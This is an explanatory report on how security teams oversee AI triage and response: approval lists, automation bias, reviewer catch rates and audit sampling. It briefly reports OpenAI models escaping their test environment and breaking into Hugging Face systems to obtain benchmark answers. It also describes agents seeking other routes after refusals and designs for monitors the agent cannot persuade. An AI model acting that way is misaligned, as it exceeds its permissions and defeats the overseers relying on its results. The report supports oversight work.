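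A team can check calibration by comparing the AI's stated confidence with what investigators later found. It may soon have hundreds of laptop cases but only four database cases a year, which is too few to distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 5%. That would leave the least evidence for databases, where the threshold matters most. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the exact probabilities Chow's rule requires are impossible to know in practice. It proposes instead limiting the share of cases that the system may pass to a person, which a manager can count.

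Unfamiliar attacks cause worse trouble, because the AI may misclassify them with high confidence. In *A2C*, Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), from Australia's national science agency, explain that a classifier trained on five kinds of network activity will try to fit a sixth kind into one of the five. They therefore put a separate "rejector" in front of the classifier to recognise unfamiliar cases and send them to a person. The designers have to train the rejector without examples of the attacks it is meant to recognise, since nobody has seen those yet.

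Deferring a case to a person helps only if the person knows more than the AI. In a simulation on an old set of intrusion data, the AI alone scored 33%, and deferring to a simulated expert raised this to only 35%, probably because the expert recognised few of the unfamiliar intrusions. On a set of ordinary images, the same step raised the score from 37% to 65%. When the expert and a second AI explored the difficult cases together, the score on the intrusion data rose to as much as 96%, but both were software, so this is weak evidence of what analysts would achieve.

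Confidence thresholds can also conflict with official advice. In the joint guidance, the agencies say that designers or operators, not the AI, should decide when an action needs human approval. With a threshold, a person sets the number, but the AI's own confidence score determines which cases people review. The two are compatible if operators first decide which types of action the AI may ever take alone, and use confidence only within those types.

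### Three objections to the cost rule

The dollar amounts are guesses, but the rule shows how far off they would have to be to change the decision. Requiring approval to isolate a laptop would be worth the expense only if a wrong isolation cost nearly $20,000, about 40 times the estimate. For the database, the break-even point is about $136,000. If the company knows only that the database loss would be between $50,000 and $1 million, it can't use the rule to decide whether to require approval.

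Rare disasters are a more serious problem, because an average can hide them. Suppose that one in every 1,000 wrongly isolated laptops controls medical equipment, and that isolating it causes a loss of $20 million. That possibility adds $20,000 to the average loss. The laptop gate now saves about $718 and costs $685, so it is worth having. But it would be better to identify the few laptops that control equipment and require approval only for those. The average also doesn't show whether the company could survive the loss.

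The rule also assumes that p is a fixed property of the AI, but attackers can change it. The 2026 survey describes attackers who craft attacks that look harmless to a classifier, and notes that studies of production systems seldom report defences against this. An attacker might also imitate an intrusion so that the AI cuts off a healthy database. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) models the choice of which alerts to investigate as a game in which attacker and defender respond to each other. A SOC can therefore send a random share of the AI's most confident cases to a person, so that an attacker cannot count on a high confidence score to avoid review.

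### Approval lists and limits on scale

All three objections are reasons to use fixed rules for the worst cases. An approval list specifies the types of action that always need a person's approval, however confident the AI is. Using it doesn't require an estimate of p, and an attacker who fools the AI still has to get past the reviewer.

Strike48's agents investigate on their own, but a person must approve every containment or repair action. AiSOC ranks actions by "blast radius", meaning how much they can disrupt, and lets each customer choose the highest level at which the AI may act without approval.

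| Action | AiSOC's blast radius | Strike48's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Minimal | No approval |
| Quarantine a file | Low | Approval |
| Reset a password | Medium | Approval |
| Isolate a computer or disable an account | High | Approval |

In AiSOC, high-impact actions wait for approval even at the most permissive setting, unless the customer has listed that type of action in advance. The customer can limit each listing to certain targets and give it an expiry date, so a company can let the AI isolate office laptops but still require approval for servers. Another class, "critical", always requires approval, although AiSOC has not yet put any action in it. The documented decision steps use the type of action and its target, not the AI's confidence.

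Under the cost rule, Strike48's line is too strict for office laptops. It is too loose for alerts, because its agents decide without approval which ones are false positives. But a single line is easier to explain and audit, and a company with no figures of its own could reasonably start there.

A list of actions that need approval can miss some. For example, nobody at the gym would probably have thought to list "remove a customer from the waiting list". It is safer to list what the AI may do alone and require approval for everything else. The list also has to be outside the AI's control. In July 2026, ASD (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models left their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark. Instructing an AI to ask first would be weak protection against such behaviour, so software that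 the AI cannot alter has to block the action until a person approves it. People can also weaken a list. An AiSOC administrator, for example, can exempt a type of action from approval, although the system logs the exemption.

Limiting the scale of automated actions caps the damage from mistakes that no list anticipates. For automated responses on internet-facing services, ASD's ACSC recommends actions that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". Defender limits scale by requiring a person to approve an investigation's expansion to ten or more devices. If a company lets its AI isolate at most five laptops an hour, one bad verdict costs about $2,500 before an analyst has to look, compared with $100,000 for 200 laptops.

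The limit slows the response to a real attack. If ransomware is spreading through the office, the sixth laptop stays connected until someone approves its isolation. A company can shorten this delay by having the system page an analyst when it isolates the fourth laptop, so that she is already reading the case when the approval request arrives.

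## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

An approval gate is worth its cost only if the reviewer refuses enough of the wrong proposals. In the database example, the company broke even when its reviewers caught about 48% of them. Mistakes do get past people. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports a survey by ISC2, a professional association, in which 89% of respondents said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. The survey can't give a catch rate because it leaves out the mistakes that people stopped. In the experiments that measured one, reviewers caught between about 14% and 60% of mistakes, depending on the task and the reviewers.

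### How a reviewer can look and still miss it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links it to mental shortcuts and to users' belief that the system's judgment is better than their own. The bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort. An approval screen creates the same imbalance if approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written reason.

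Reviewers check less as they tire, with or without AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, the completeness of manual investigations in one benchmark fell by 29% across the scenarios, and AI support halved the drop. The benchmark came from the vendor Dropzone, and Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* describes how it compared security professionals working with and without AI. Completeness is only a rough guide to how many errors a person catches, but the result gives reason to doubt that analysts would stay attentive without the AI.

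Even an alert reviewer can miss an AI's mistake if the approval request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports evidently fall into both groups. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in products on the market are just a raw command on a single line.

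A SOC analyst often has the opposite problem, because they see a fluent summary instead of the evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, a vendor's article, describes one way this can happen. An AI searches several systems for signs of an attack. Some searches find nothing and others fail silently, but the model can't distinguish between the two. It then reports no evidence of an attack, although it never examined the system the attacker is using. A reviewer who reads only the report cannot tell that a search failed.

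### Too little time

Five analysts who each spend six hours a day on review have 1,800 minutes between them. If the AI produces 1,000 items a day for them to check, each item gets 1.8 minutes. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the load on large organisations at more than 3,000 alerts a day, which would leave the same team less than 36 seconds for each.

AI doesn't necessarily make each check quicker. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes 32 interviews with security professionals. AI tools reduced the number of alerts, but staff had to interpret explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails, and decide whether they could defend acting on them.

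If a thorough check takes ten minutes, the team can check 180 of the day's 1,000 items and must leave the other 820 unchecked. Whether this catches more errors than glancing at all 1,000 depends on how fast the catch rate falls as the time per item shrinks. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 items are wrong and a glance catches 20% of errors. Glancing at everything would then catch four. A random sample of 180 items would include only 3.6 of the errors on average, and thorough checks with a 70% catch rate would catch about 2.5 of them.

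Thorough checks stop more errors once the team can choose which items to check. If it can pick 180 items of which 5% are wrong, those items contain nine errors and the team stops about six. These figures are invented, but the comparison applies more widely. A team that checks fewer items needs some way to find the doubtful ones, or it may stop fewer errors than before.

### Experiments with security analysts

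Few controlled experiments have given wrong AI advice to security professionals. Thurner and colleagues leave a comparison of senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without AI, to future research.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the best published test. Bono works for Microsoft and tested the phishing agent described earlier. He had 167 outside security analysts each sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Fifty-two analysts had no AI, 56 saw the agent's verdict and could read its explanation, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order, suspicious ones first, without knowing that an agent existed.

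The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono put two into each queue, a phishing email marked "not malicious" and a harmless email marked "malicious". He also told the analysts who saw the verdicts that roughly 80% of "malicious" and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts right, with the agent | Analysts right, without it |
|---|---|---|
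| Phishing, called malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, called not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Phishing, wrongly called not malicious | 54% | 83% |

The last row shows automation bias clearly. Analysts missed 17% of these phishing emails when they worked alone and 46% when the agent had called them harmless. For the emails wrongly called malicious, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, noting that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without AI. He may be right, but each analyst saw only one email wrongly called malicious. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 13 points better to 25 points worse.

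The agent's advice helped overall. Weighted by the mix of emails in the queue, the percentages imply that analysts were right about 83% of the time with the agent and 68% without it. But the agent alone, including its two planted mistakes, was right on 23 of 25 emails, or 92%. On average, each analyst corrected one wrong verdict and overturned about three correct ones. Most of the overturned verdicts concerned harmless mail, where a mistake does less harm than a missed attack, so the raw score makes the analysts' judgment look worse than it was. Still, when most of the AI's verdicts are right, reviewers can wrongly reject more of them than they correct.

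Bono argues that people should review only the emails the agent flags, which is how the product already works, because reviewers tend to agree with its "not malicious" verdicts anyway. His data, however, give some support for reviewing every email. In this queue, analysts would have found about 70% of the phishing by checking only flagged emails, compared with 81% by checking everything. Each analyst had to review 20 more emails to find, on average, about half of one more phishing email, which a bank might consider worthwhile.

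The experiment has limits besides its small number of planted errors. Microsoft was testing its own product. The analysts worked in a survey form, and their pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. They were using the agent for the first time, so they had no habits for working with it. The wrongly cleared email always appeared after the first five for analysts with the agent but could appear anywhere for the control group, so tiredness may explain a little of the difference.

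The other security experiments are smaller and narrower. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, all with an AI recommendation attached. Nobody did the task without AI, so the study can only compare ways of explaining a recommendation. Rajhans works for the vendor Palo Alto Networks.

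*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared 11 master's students working alone with 10 who could use a language model. Of the assisted students, 88% judged one legitimate email correctly, compared with 18% of the others. The assisted students were less reliable on a hard question about matching defences to threats. The students chose their own models and nobody planted errors, so the study shows that a model's help can mislead people, but not how often it does.

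*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that points people to the relevant features of a network alert. The participants, who had little expertise, scored 65.4% alone and 86.5% after a single round of help. With repeated rounds of help, their score fell back to 65.4%, perhaps because they always did that version last.

Trust may also depend on first impressions. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that some participants in a simulated SOC gradually came to accept the tool's recommendations almost automatically after a run of good advice. Others met a misleading recommendation early and kept overriding the tool after it had improved. Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when they were worded assertively. However, the paper says that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which makes it hard to tell what separated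 those who met an early error from those who didn't.

### Evidence from other fields

Medicine has better-controlled evidence that wrong advice can worsen a competent person's decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time with an inaccurate AI. This result doesn't transfer directly to a SOC, where most of the advice would be right, but it shows that professional training doesn't guarantee that people will catch an AI's mistakes.

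People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and cadets did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Warning reviewers about automation bias could therefore backfire if it only makes them reject advice more often.

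### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026.

The company reads the newer figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It might be, but the rate alone can't establish that. If only 3% of the requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. The share of proposals that a reviewer rejects, called the override rate, is

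override rate = p·q + (1 − p)·f

where p is again the AI's error rate, q the catch rate and f the rate of mistaken rejections. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and rejects 2% of the good proposals has an override rate of 5.4%. Someone who catches only 32% and rejects 4% of the good ones has exactly the same rate.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything. This is limited evidence that they catch mistakes, because a plan is a different kind of request and a user may reject one out of preference without finding anything dangerous in it. The approval figure also leaves out people who have stopped reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

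To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

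This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous actions, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. It is weaker evidence of what a security analyst would catch, because the testers were working in a test environment, on projects they had no stake in. Anthropic also published the result to justify making its automated check the default. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users in those sessions had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

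Approval rates are most misleading when they are used to justify asking users for approval less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A product that stops asking because the user has always said yes could be relying on approvals given out of fatigue.

### Remedies and the tests of them

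A reviewer who judges the case before seeing the AI's answer can compare it with her own opinion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't change how often these wrong reversals happened, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% rate of wrong reversals is a share of all assessments, and it would be higher if it counted only those where the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how much the initial estimate helped.

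Bono's control group shows roughly how analysts in a SOC would perform without seeing the AI's verdicts. Those analysts caught far more of the phishing that the agent would have cleared, but they also called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the verdicts. Judging an alert before seeing the verdict also takes as long as a full investigation, so it is sensible for auditing a sample of closed alerts but probably too slow for every alert.

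Reviewers need to see the raw evidence to catch the AI's mistakes, but seeing it is not enough. The analysts in Bono's study had screenshots, the full text of each email and its links, and still missed 46% of the phishing that the agent had cleared.

How the evidence is presented seems to matter, but more explanation doesn't always improve review. In Rajhans's experiment, accuracy was 65% with a confidence display alone, 71% with a short written rationale, and 78% when the screen explained what would have changed the AI's recommendation. It reached 82% when people saw the confidence first and could choose to open a rationale. Novices trusted the written rationales too much. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to an AI's predictions about income and reoffending made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance.

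Anthropic went further with its automated check and withheld the agent's explanations from it. The check receives the user's request and the agent's next action, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and tool results made the check perform worse. Nobody has shown that people would react the same way, but an approval screen could easily show the action, its target and its effect above the AI's reasons.

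The usual remedy for reviewer fatigue is to send reviewers fewer requests, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

| Who decided what needed approval | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
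|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed it | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with only three legitimate ones, but people still didn't block more of the unrequested actions. People who set their own rules blocked fewer, mostly because they had set the rules to "ask" and then said yes. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. A session of 18 requests is also too short to produce much fatigue, so a SOC might benefit more from a shorter queue. Some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were also hard to object to. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a shorter queue will make people more careful.

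An AI can also withhold its answer when it is unsure, so that the person has nothing to copy. In the clinical experiment, this raised accuracy from 50% to 55%, still below the 62% that clinicians achieved alone. False negatives also increased. If a SOC hides uncertain verdicts, it should check separately whether analysts miss more attacks, since an alert without a verdict may look unimportant.

A second reviewer helps to the extent that she catches mistakes the first one missed. Two people who each catch 70% would together catch 91% if their errors were independent. Anthropic's figures show that two checks can be far from independent. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers had caught 13.6% of those as well, they would have added about 16 catches, but they added only six. Two analysts who read the same AI summary could easily miss whatever it leaves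 out, so the second should start from the raw logs.

Adding a second kind of oversight may weaken the first. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that people who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when needed look less closely at its approval requests.

### Measuring a gate

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to insert known errors among the real items and count how many the reviewers stop. Suppose a team inserts 40 wrong database isolations over several months and its analysts refuse 28. The measured catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. Even the lower end is above the 48% at which the database gate breaks even. With the same catch rate in only ten tests, the interval would be too wide to show that the gate does better than break even.

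The tests should include both attacks that the AI labelled harmless and false alarms, because the two kinds of error affected Bono's analysts very differently. They should occur as often at the end of a shift as at the beginning. If tests are much more common than real errors, reviewers may become unusually suspicious, and the results will overstate how well they normally catch mistakes. The software must ensure that approving a test item has no effect, as in Anthropic's study. Staff should know that tests take place, and managers should use the results to fix the gate. If managers use them to punish people, analysts will learn to refuse anything doubtful.

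Errors inserted to test reviewers can also train them. Matt Bromiley, who wrote the SANS AI Survey report, told Help Net Security in *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) that lectures can't teach an analyst how much to doubt a given output. Good training, he said, condenses the practice analysts need into a setting where mistakes do little harm.

The override rate is easier to collect, but a team has to re-examine some of the rejections to learn how many were justified. A sudden change is still worth investigating. If overrides fall from 6% to 1%, the AI may have improved, the alerts may have become easier, or the reviewers may have given up. The team can test whether reviewers have given up by inserting errors and checking how many they catch.

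Review time is most useful as a warning sign. If the median review takes four seconds for cases that contain a page of logs, people aren't reading the logs, although four seconds may be enough for the fiftieth copy of the same attachment. A long review doesn't show that the analyst checked the case carefully, since they may have left it open while doing something else.

To find mistakes that got through, the *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a practitioner's runbook for SOCs, tells analysts to check a small random sample of the alerts that the AI closed or escalated in the past 24 hours. For each mistake, they record the AI's decision and confidence, the corrected outcome, and any context that the AI lacked. The team can then calculate the reversal rate, which is the share of closed alerts that people reopen. Random selection is essential because analysts who reopen only the cases that later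 caused trouble will never count an intrusion that nobody noticed.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no errors. If the AI's true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The sample therefore rules out error rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates, so 10,000 decisions could still include 100 errors.

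As a rule of thumb, if a sample of checks finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about three divided by the number of checks. In the earlier example, reviewing a closed alert was worthwhile if more than about one closure in 700 hid a real attack. To show that the rate is lower than that, the team would need about 2,100 checks that found no missed attacks. At ten minutes each, these would take 350 hours, which is all of the five analysts' review time for nearly 12 days.

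The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she catches only 70% of them, the error rate could still be about 1.4% after 300 clean checks. The result also applies only to closed alerts as a whole. If just 15 of the 300 are database alerts, the error rate for that group could be as high as 18%. A team that cares most about its databases should sample database alerts separately, at a higher rate, and keep the results separate.

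### When to widen or withdraw the AI's freedom to act

The company can use the same arithmetic to decide when an action no longer needs approval. Under the cost rule, that is when the company is confident that the AI's error rate is below the break-even point. It should compare the break-even point with the highest error rate consistent with its sample, since an AI that made no errors in 20 cases could still have an error rate of 14%.

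For isolating laptops, the break-even error rate was 69%, so almost any decent record is enough. For databases it was 3.5%, and showing that the error rate is below that would take about 85 cases in a row without an error, or 21 years at four cases a year. The company could gather evidence faster through exercises if they resemble real incidents closely enough. Otherwise, it should keep the database gate.

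The correct answers in this record have to come from investigations, or from analysts who judged the cases without seeing the AI's verdict. Approvals alone are not enough, because reviewers may have approved actions out of fatigue. It is also safer to expand the AI's authority one type of action at a time, with an hourly cap on those actions, and to keep sampling afterwards.

A low catch rate is a reason to change the approval gate, but it is not evidence that the AI is reliable. If analysts stop only 20% of the AI's wrong proposals to isolate a database, the company can show them better evidence, give them more time, or stop the AI from proposing isolations. Anthropic replaced most manual approval with an automated check after its testers did badly, which is defensible for routine coding. It still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves. The reason,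 given in its earlier article, is that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, which makes it "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. A company can test whether its team reviews that carefully by inserting errors and counting how many the team catches.

A team should need less evidence to withdraw the AI's permission to act without approval than to extend it. One seriously harmful action is enough to suspend that type of action while somebody investigates. For smaller errors, the team can set a limit in advance. If it believes the AI is wrong 1% of the time, four errors in 100 random checks is a reasonable trigger, because an AI with that error rate would make four or more less than 2% of the time. The AI's past record also becomes a less reliable guide when there is a new model, a new source of logs or a change in attackers'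 behaviour, so the AI should again need approval for the riskier actions until the team has fresh results. There seems to be no published trial comparing such triggers in a SOC, so the exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

Some products already reduce an agent's autonomy automatically. Claude Code goes back to asking the user when Anthropic's check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. Repeated blocks are a sensible signal because they may mean that the agent keeps trying to reach the same forbidden result. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents are built to look for another route when someone refuses a request.

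Restoring human approval takes reviewers' time, which a team may have reassigned when it removed the approval gate. If 1,000 decisions a day return to five analysts, they will again have 1.8 minutes for each and may catch very few mistakes. The team should decide beforehand which actions it would suspend, so that its analysts have time to review the rest.

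## Review in threat detection and response

How a security operations center (SOC) should check its AI depends largely on who would notice the AI's mistakes, since users will complain about a wrongly locked account but not about a wrongly closed alert.

### One suspicious login

In a hypothetical case, a clerk signs in to her work account from Leeds at 08:55, and someone signs in to the same account from Singapore at 09:20. This triggers what security teams call an "impossible traveller" alert, because nobody could make the journey in 25 minutes. An intruder may have the clerk's password, or her phone may have connected through a company network that sends its traffic via Singapore. The security chief of an enterprise with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that it already uses a language model to triage these alerts.

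The AI starts with enrichment, adding facts to the alert such as who owns the account and whether anyone has reported the Singapore address. It then correlates the login with other events, looking for signs such as a new rule that forwards the clerk's email to an outsider. After reaching a verdict, it closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst. If the login is an attack, the AI or the analyst ends the open sessions and disables the account, which someone later restores.

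| Step | Possible error | Who would notice | Oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | A search fails or returns an outdated record | Only someone who looks at the search results | Audit, with an automatic flag on failed and empty searches |
| Correlation | The AI misses the forwarding rule or links an unrelated event | An analyst who knows what is normal at the company | Audit |
| Verdict | The AI takes the company's own network for an intruder, or the reverse | The clerk, if someone asks her | An analyst decides uncertain cases, and audit covers the rest |
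| Closure | The AI closes a real attack | Nobody, until the damage appears | Approval if the evidence is thin, otherwise audit |
| Escalation | The AI passes on a false alarm | The analyst who receives it | The analyst's own investigation |
| Containment | The AI locks the clerk out for no reason | The clerk, within minutes | Supervision |
| Recovery | The intruder still has a way in | Nobody, until the intruder returns | Approval |

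Enrichment needs no approval as long as the AI can only read data. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a read-only assistant that researchers built while working as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months. A failed run wasted an investigation but changed nothing on the network. But an error at this step can pass into the verdict. On one ticket, the assistant listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

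Analysts at the university distrusted the assistant's written summaries, even when they were correct, and used the assistant on three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted, which the text-only model could not have invented, and analysts used it on 105 tickets in the next nine weeks. Other changes may have contributed to the increase, but the analysts' preference for screenshots was sensible because a screenshot lets them check a fact without repeating the search. It can't show them whether the assistant missed a search it should have made.

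Correlation errors can look convincing because each fact is true. In another of the university's cases, an alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background. The assistant reported the malware as though it were on the computer in question, although its own search had found no matching activity there.

The verdict often depends on local knowledge that the AI lacks. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft. The university's assistant marked 40 of its 108 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved one service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students often use it. In the clerk's case, a phone call asking whether she had just signed in might settle the matter. Email would be less reliable because the intruder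 may be reading her mail.

Mistakes in recovery can go unnoticed. After an intruder gets into a clerk's account, someone has to reset the password and remove any forwarding rules or sign-in devices the intruder added before she gets the account back. If the AI overlooks one, the account still works, so the clerk has no reason to report a problem. A person should therefore approve the restoration. The clerk is already locked out, so a ten-minute check adds little to her delay.

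### Speed and correctness in studies of SOC work

An AI can make these steps faster without making the result more accurate, and several of the best-known studies say little about accuracy.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the study of 3,090 queries mentioned earlier. The 45 analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, and used GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. They asked mostly about commands found in logs and similar technical details (31% of queries) or for help with writing (22%), and another 11% of queries concerned code.

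The analysts made the decisions themselves, but the model could hardly have made them, because it had no access to eSentire's security systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 made little use of the model. The researchers analysed the questions without grading the answers, so their study shows what analysts wanted help with, but not whether the help made investigations faster or more accurate.

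The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Dropzone benchmark with the fatigue result described earlier, did measure both. Dropzone AI calls the study independent, but the company released it "in partnership with" the alliance, and the study tests Dropzone's own product. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study randomly assigned 148 security professionals to work with or without the product. Each person investigated two simulated alerts.

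| | Unauthorised access to cloud storage | Failed logins |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved with the AI | 45% | 61% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 97% | 85% |
| Accuracy without it | 86% | 81% |

The gain in speed is large in both cases, but the gain in accuracy is much less certain. If the two groups were about equal in size and the percentages are shares of people who got the answer right, the four-point difference on the failed logins could easily be due to chance. The alliance advertises "22–29% higher accuracy" in its summary, but the gains in these figures are 11 and 4 percentage points, or about 13% and 5% in relative terms.

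Both alerts had also already reached the stage where a person had to confirm an attack. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the AI would help analysts notice an attack that it had labeled harmless. Microsoft's phishing agent misled the analysts in Bono's trial when it made that mistake.

The evidence on speed from the university is weaker. Of the three main users, one closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another took 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving may be larger. But the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, and nobody independently checked whether they closed them correctly.

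A newer test measured correctness directly, without human reviewers. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded logs from an attack scenario through a working SIEM. The AI received one alert at a time and chose what to search for before dismissing or escalating it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. The researchers tried five ways of organising the same model's work, from a single quick investigation to repeated self-checking.

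Every version missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The quick investigation did best although it used the least computing, and the version that used the most had the worst overall score.

The researchers then designed a system to correct the failures they saw. One AI agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. A much smaller model scored almost as well with the same design, so how the work is organised seems to matter more than the model's size.

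The 3.1% may be too optimistic for a real SOC. The researchers tested the new design on the same alerts they had used to study the failures, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules for detecting suspicious web requests. The main model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. The study is more useful for showing how AI triage fails than for predicting how often a current product will fail.

*CORTEX* (2025), which also divides the investigation among specialised agents, reports substantially fewer false positives than a single agent produced. A drop in false positives alone does not show that triage has become more accurate, because an AI can achieve it simply by closing more alerts. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the version that sent the fewest alerts to analysts missed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

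### Closed alerts

Wrongly closing an alert is often worse than wrongly escalating it, but AI does not necessarily investigate more carefully before closing one. In four of the five versions that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the AI found fewer records, on average, before closing an alert than before escalating one.

Human reviewers may not compensate for this. In the university's counts, analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts but softened eight of its 30 "malicious" ones. This pattern could reflect automation bias, or the assistant may have been right about all 38; nobody reinvestigated the tickets to check.

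A SOC could have a person approve every closure, audit a random sample, or audit mostly unusual ones. Suppose the AI closes 900 alerts a day, and two of them are real attacks. As before, a thorough check takes ten minutes and catches 70% of wrong closures. Suppose also that 90 of the closures are unusual in some way, and that these include one of the two attacks on average.

| What people check each day | Analyst time | Wrong closures found |
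|---|---|---|
| All 900 closures, before the AI closes them | 150 hours | 1.4 a day |
| 60 closures chosen at random | 10 hours | One every 11 days |
| 40 unusual closures and 20 random others | 10 hours | One every 3 days |

Approving every closure catches the most mistakes, and does so before the alert leaves the queue. But it would take 150 hours a day, or about 19 analysts working eight-hour shifts, who could investigate the alerts themselves in that time. Approving every closure is more practical for a small queue or for a few kinds of alert where a missed attack would be disastrous.

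Random sampling finds fewer mistakes, but it shows how often the AI is wrong across all closures. Expel, which runs security operations for other companies, used random sampling to check analysts' work before AI agents were common. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes a daily check of 20 alerts out of about 500. An inspector checks the analyst's work on each alert against a list of what the analyst should have done, and the day's work fails if the sample contains more than four defects.

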